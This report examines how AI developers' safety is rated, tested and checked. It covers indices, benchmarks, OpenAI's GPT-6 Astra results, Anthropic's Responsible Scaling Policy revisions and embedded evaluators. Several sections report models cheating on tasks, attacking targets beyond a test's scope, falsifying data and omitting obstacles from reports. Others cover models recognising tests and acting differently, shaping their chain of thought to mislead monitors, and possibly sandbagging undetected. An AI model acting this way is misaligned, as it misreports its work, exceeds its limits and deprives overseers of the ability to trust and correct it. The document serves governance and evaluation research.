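| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not rated | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, though its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The ranking also depends on how the categories are weighted. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta on current harms but finished behind it overall. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

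Some indicators measure a company's dealings with the institute. One is whether the company answered the survey, and xAI, for the first time, did not. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so a company that disagrees with the statement may lose marks for its opinion.

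Companies have objected that the grades miss much of their work. After the July 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* that its approach to safety extended well beyond what the raters had captured. The institute partly concedes this objection, saying that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. It also has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The latest edition added an indicator on military use, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations of military ties.

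A second rating would help less if it relied on the same documents as the first. SaferAI, another nonprofit, ranks developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades in that domain, so agreement between the two would only weakly confirm those grades.

### Testing the models themselves

Test scores don't depend on how well a company describes itself, but they may measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, combined models' results on general tests into one capability score and checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. For two well-known benchmarks, one on moral judgement and one on avoiding common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8, so a developer could raise its "safety" score just by building a more capable model. Other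 benchmarks showed little correlation with capability, and on a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse.

Newer tests focus on what models do when they act for a user. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI cheats to get a good result without doing the task properly. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI reads.

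Models rank differently on cheating and on resistance to prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best. Attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the most vulnerable model, which came from Nvidia. If general capability explained both results, the same models should have led both rankings.

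Google's results also show how hard it is to derive a company's score from its models' scores. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November, cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer choosing a model can use those figures directly, but an investor comparing companies would have to decide which models to count.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, although this makes the items harder for outsiders to criticise. It has commercial ties to the industry, since it runs private evaluations for developers and built 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. Nvidia ranked last on prompt injection, which suggests that the partnership did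 not get it a good score there.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of one number

OpenAI already uses safety scores to sell its products. According to Transformer, it launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". One of the tests behind that claim put the model in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and chances to do something the user hadn't wanted, such as making an unauthorised payment or leaking data. Astra did something unwanted 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

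Customers would not see an improvement that large. By default, OpenAI gives both models instructions on when to stop and ask for approval. With those instructions, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. Other results moved in different directions:

| OpenAI's measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcomes at work, without approval instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unwanted outcomes at work, with approval instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
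| Trying to get round a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of being tested, in the same tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Success in controlling its own written reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Astra does better in the first four rows and worse in the last two. The last two matter because OpenAI uses other AI systems to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for signs of misbehaviour. A model that can control this text could use it to mislead the monitor. Astra also tends to write a shorter chain of thought and to leave out incriminating details more often.

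The rows can't be collapsed into a ranking, because the rate of undetected misbehaviour also depends on the monitor: it is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor missed 5% of Sol's unwanted outcomes and 30% of Astra's (invented figures). Then 0.94% of Sol's tasks would end in undetected misbehaviour, and 1.02% of Astra's, even though Astra misbehaves much less often. Without the approval instructions, Astra loses its advantage once the monitor misses 5.5 times as large a share of its misbehaviour as of Sol's; with them, the threshold falls to 2.7 times.

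OpenAI hasn't published those shares for ordinary use. In a test where it told Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught almost all of the sabotage, but OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes didn't assign it the most urgent priority. OpenAI also wrote that if Astra secretly did badly on a test on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

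Outside testers didn't reach a single verdict either. The UK AI Security Institute ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in up to half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

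### When a model recognises the test

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected an emissions test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

One small experiment suggests how much this can change a score. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs of a task. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author had spent only a couple of days on the work and called it very tentative.

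Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's test of respecting warnings and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

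What the models thought the test was for seems to explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found that merely telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The real situations matched the test only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

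These distortions were larger for some models than for others, so they can change how models rank. Suppose one model passes a test 60% of the time and another 50%. If the first does 10.2 points better in real use and the second 37.4 points better, their true rates are 70.2% and 87.4%, and the test has ranked them in the wrong order.

The problem is likely to grow. OpenAI says that its models get better at spotting tests with each generation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months. GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads Gray Swan's list on reward hacking, showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi).

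In December 2026, OpenAI described combining fixed tests with monitoring of real use and AI auditors that search for failures. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. But RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that such searches don't show how often a failure occurs in ordinary work. The rate of serious misbehaviour in real use would be the nearest equivalent to road deaths per mile. Developers hold the records needed to calculate that rate, so customers could use it to compare developers only if someone else checked the figures.

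## Making public commitments that hold under competition

A test score describes an existing model, but outsiders have only a developer's promises as evidence of what it will do if its next model scores badly. They can hold the developer to a promise, and rivals can match it, only if the promise is specific enough to test.

### What makes a pledge testable

A testable pledge specifies a triggering event, an action and a date. Someone has to decide whether the developer has met it, and breaking it has to have consequences for the developer.

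Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a pledge that passes most of these tests. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting them. The goal covered its filters against chemical and biological weapons and had a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran between April and September, and announced in October that it had finished early. The action and the date were clear. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and a miss would have had few consequences for it because it describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

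Promises that companies made to governments hold up less well. In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later.

| Pledge | Trigger | Action | Date | Who decides | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023: report on new models | Release of a "significant" model | Publish its capabilities, limits and risks | None stated | The company | None stated |
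| Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | None needed | Publish it | February 2025 | Anyone can check | Embarrassment |
| Seoul, 2024: stop if the risk is too high | Safeguards can't keep risk below a threshold | Don't develop or deploy the model | None stated | The company, which also sets the threshold | None stated |
| Anthropic, 2026: beat the bug bounty | None needed | Match or exceed outsiders at finding jailbreaks | January 2027 | Anthropic | Embarrassment |

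Anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish a document. A promise to stop if a model crosses a threshold matters far more for safety, but it is harder to check because the company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and matched each level of capability to the safeguards it would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

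OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk and ruled out releasing any model still rated high after safeguards were applied. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three documents tie protections to capabilities in the same way, though their terms differ.

This looks like a race to the top, but the dates also fit a response to government pressure. Anthropic says it wanted its policy to serve as an example for other companies, and two of its main rivals had similar policies within eight months. But before hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and it listed "responsible capability scaling" first in its own guidance. OpenAI announced that it was working on a framework the week before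 that summit. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, when the Seoul deadline arrived.

ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models, advised Anthropic on the policy and promoted the idea to other developers, so some of the resemblance between frameworks may come from shared advisers.

The later frameworks look like a response to governments, since companies that had gone 17 months without copying Anthropic produced them when a deadline arrived. But the Seoul text includes thresholds, matching safeguards and a promise to stop, which is close to what Anthropic had already written. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's policy influenced what governments asked for, and their request then led the other companies to write their own. GovAI adds that the frameworks served as a foundation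 for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is good evidence that a leader can shape a common standard. The evidence that market pressure alone leads rivals to copy a leader is weaker and rests mainly on the example of OpenAI.

### How well companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score the eight commitments of 2023 for all 16 companies that made them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

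As with the AI Safety Index, a low score could reflect either secrecy or bad practice, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a pledge can't reassure rivals who can't check it.

The most detailed scores for the frameworks that followed Seoul come from SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or said what capability would make it pause development.

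Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion. That is 17 percentage points higher than the best framework scored, but it still misses nearly half of what SaferAI looked for. These scores measure the frameworks' quality by SaferAI's standards, so a company could score low even if it fully kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

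Several companies also released models before the safety reports on them, or without any report:

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, in brief |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August |

Google said that its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no report because it wasn't a frontier model. Both defences rely on words that the pledges left undefined and the companies defined for themselves. xAI had less room to argue because it had set a deadline. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months, but it didn't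 publish the revision until August.

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow their own published frameworks. The fines make breaking these commitments more expensive, but they also give developers a reason to promise less.

### How the promises loosened

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

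This clause does fairly well on the tests above. An outside event triggers it, and the announcement would let others see that OpenAI had used the exception. Its weakness is that OpenAI only has to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival, which may have almost none.

Other developers had already written similar exceptions. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Exceptions can therefore spread among rivals as readily as safeguards, though the dates don't prove that any developer copied another.

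By July 2026, Anthropic had revised its policy eight times:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between full evaluations, up from three; makes required tests and safeguards less specific; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one; adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
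| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires the third safety level to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the promise to pause with commitments that depend on competitors; introduces regular risk reports and a public roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
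| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold; limits guaranteed access to fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, especially those that gave the trust more power. Others loosened a requirement soon after it began to constrain Anthropic. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late, reported this itself, and then doubled the interval between evaluations. It argued, reasonably, that rushing evaluations made them worse, and the delay did no apparent harm. Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the third safety level.

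Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set its weapons threshold at AI that could significantly help a skilled team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 loosened the threshold by requiring only damage comparable to COVID-19, but tightened it by requiring that the AI be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. If a developer can rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it, its promise is weaker than the wording suggests, even if every revision improves the definition.

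Version 3.0 was the largest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 split that commitment into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, such as keeping detailed logs of its own AI development, and recommendations for the whole industry, which include the stronger protections. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

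### What Anthropic now owes if its rivals are careful, or careless

The promises that replaced the pause are in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the threshold for automated research. A model could cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress is, or looks set to be, twice as fast as before, plausibly largely because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to speed up further.

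The appendix covers three situations.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic must reduce risk at least as much as they do. In this case too, it must delay if necessary.

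If a single competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but it need not delay anything. This is the closest Anthropic's policy comes to requiring a race to the top.

The appendix has no commitment for the case that worries people most, where Anthropic has a dangerous model and a close rival is careless. Anthropic could still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so. If it went ahead partly because other companies' models were already imposing a high level of risk, it would have to publish a comparison with competitors and describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act. When that comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. These procedures do constrain Anthropic, but it can follow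 them without making anything safer.

Each duty to delay also requires clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic has no such duty when it is uncertain about them. It concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision in ordinary cases.

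### A threshold that Anthropic has declared met

The policy faced its first serious test in the autumn of 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a safety report saying that the model did not meet the research threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. In a filing to investors the next day, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

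Others thought that Anthropic might have reached the threshold earlier. METR (formerly ARC Evals) examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress was running at 1.97 times the earlier pace, against a threshold of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the same work as showing that it had.

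A trigger this hard to measure gives a developer a lot of discretion. To Anthropic's credit, it used that discretion to declare the threshold met based on forecasts, before any released model had qualified. But Zinner points out that the forecasts are confidential, so nobody can check the declaration from public documents. He also found no separate announcement of it on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

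The declaration probably didn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything. It isn't clear that a finding about future models makes any particular model "highly capable". Even if it does, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that OpenAI was far behind. It also couldn't easily show that OpenAI had a strong argument for safety, since OpenAI admits that it would probably not notice if a model deliberately did badly on a test. When Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks that November, it described the delay as voluntary, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

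The policy may soon change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering an update to keep people in control of how it develops its most advanced models. Its October roadmap also includes plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

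### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, like the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, because the total risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and its influence over policy.

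The models discussed earlier partly support this. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a careful team that loses protects nobody. But in Gan's model, a lone slowdown still achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would, which was too little but did not backfire. A lone slowdown would backfire only if the loss of the careful developer's research and influence outweighed the danger that developer stopped adding, and nobody has measured either.

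The timing weakens Anthropic's case. Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up its promise because it expected pressure from careless rivals, before it had to choose between the promise and its competitive position.

The main objection to the new policy is that it gives rivals an excuse to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI may relax its own if another company is careless, Google DeepMind's participation may depend on what others do, and Anthropic won't follow its own strongest recommendations alone. All three could cut their safeguards, cite each other as the reason, and plausibly claim to have followed their policies. The change may also weaken future laws. If legislators base laws on company frameworks, as GovAI says they have, a policy without a firm promise to stop gives them less to build on.

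*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineering blog Tech Trenches, attacks conditional pledges in general. The engineer who writes the blog had dismissed Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did too, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival would always refuse. That is a fair criticism of any clause that requires all competitors to behave well, including the one in Anthropic's appendix. It applies less to a pledge between two or three named developers who can monitor each other.

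### When a conditional pledge is the stronger one

In the earlier worked example, where buyers pay nothing extra for care, a conditional promise works better than an unconditional one. Suppose one developer promises to be careful whatever happens, and its rival fully believes it. The rival then earns 48 by being careful and 48.7 by being hasty, so it hurries, knowing that the developer won't do the same. Now suppose the developer promises to be careful unless it sees the rival being hasty, and can react in time. Haste then leads to a contest between two hasty developers and earns the rival only 30, so it does better to be careful. Even a chance of about 4% that the developer will notice and respond is enough to make haste unprofitable.

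That result depends on what the developer does when it has no evidence of whether the rival is careful. If the developer is hasty until the rival proves itself careful, a careful rival that fails to prove it gets 22.1, less than the 30 it would get by hurrying too. The rival should then be careful only if it has at least a 31% chance of convincing the developer. Anthropic's clause about careful competitors is closer to this version, since Anthropic has to match them only once it has strong evidence that they are careful. A clause that presumed care until someone found evidence of haste would rely much less on outside checks.

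An unconditional pledge does better in other circumstances. It is enough if buyers pay even a small premium for care and the rival trusts the pledge. It is also better for the public when the rival will be hasty no matter what. The chance of disaster is 14.6% with one careful developer and one hasty one, and it rises to 20% if the careful developer copies its rival.

But that is also where the developer is most tempted to break its promise, because staying careful leaves it 7.9 worse off. Rivals who expect it to do so will ignore the promise from the start, and once the developer has broken it, they will trust its next promise less too. A developer that states its exceptions in advance can use them without breaking its word. The conditional pledge is therefore stronger when a rival would respond to it and each side can see what the other is doing. If the rival wouldn't respond, the public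 needs an unconditional pledge, with a penalty large enough to make the developer keep it.

Real developers would find this harder than the example suggests. They may learn that a rival has rushed only after it has finished a model, when restraint can no longer change the outcome and they can only match it. A conditional pledge needs evidence from inside the rival company while the work is going on, which embedded evaluators might provide.

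## Checking what developers claim

Customers who would pay for careful development, regulators who would punish rushed work, and rivals whose pledges depend on what other developers do all need the same evidence from inside a developer, and developers control most of it. Outside checks can supply this evidence only if the checkers can see it and have no reason to soften their findings.

### What the checker examines

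Most outside checks have covered one model at a time. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they tested long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and hacking. Such tests can show what a model is able to do but not whether the company acts on the results.

Outsiders can also test a safety practice. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses.

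Another option is to check a developer's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

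The broadest checks cover a whole company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of when companies release models, so it can cover dangers that arise before release, as the attack on Hugging Face did. METR also asked all four companies the same questions, which would be necessary for comparing them.

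### How far inside the checker gets

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company as embedded outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

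Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute a redaction in public as long as METR doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

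Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and later its monitoring |
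| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers |

These agreements go well beyond a test of a finished model. Apollo will send a team of six for four months, and OpenAI has promised it unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

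OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and the agreed access.

Critics object most to the limits on assessors' conversations with OpenAI employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having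 a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which includes independent assessment, and didn't mention the stronger pledge. Transluce's own description of its access is hard to reconcile with that pledge. However, this is only a pilot, and the two organisations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

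### Whether staff feel free to talk

A dispute six weeks earlier makes those limits on conversation look more serious. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that work.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that on his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question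 the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that the dismissals were a message to everyone still at OpenAI to keep quiet.

OpenAI denies all this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information. They also said that the breach of trust went beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

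Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month. Whoever is right, the affair can make employees cautious. If people might lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, they will tell it less, however good its access to documents. A written rule on what staff may share, with protection for those who follow it, would help both employees and a company with real secrets to guard.

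### Who picks and pays the checker

Good access helps little if the checker is reluctant to report what it finds. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, Gujarat required many polluting plants to commission environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations risked losing the client.

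Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. They picked about half of the plants at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

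- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient auditor or drop a strict one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

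Auditors working under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

Those figures imply that the audits caught at most about one violator in eight. In the earlier worked example, the penalty for haste had to double if inspectors caught only half the hasty developers. With audits as poor as Gujarat's, the penalty would have to be more than eight times as large.

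Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully only at the plants under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution but misreported it when their clients paid them.

Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most. Gujarat's regulator tended to reserve its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants risked the most from an honest report.

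The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment, or how much either would achieve without the repeat measurements. Evaluating AI also differs from measuring soot, because an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions, while two competent evaluators may read the same evidence about a model differently. Still, the trial measured actual harm as well as reports, which the studies of restaurant grades struggled to do.

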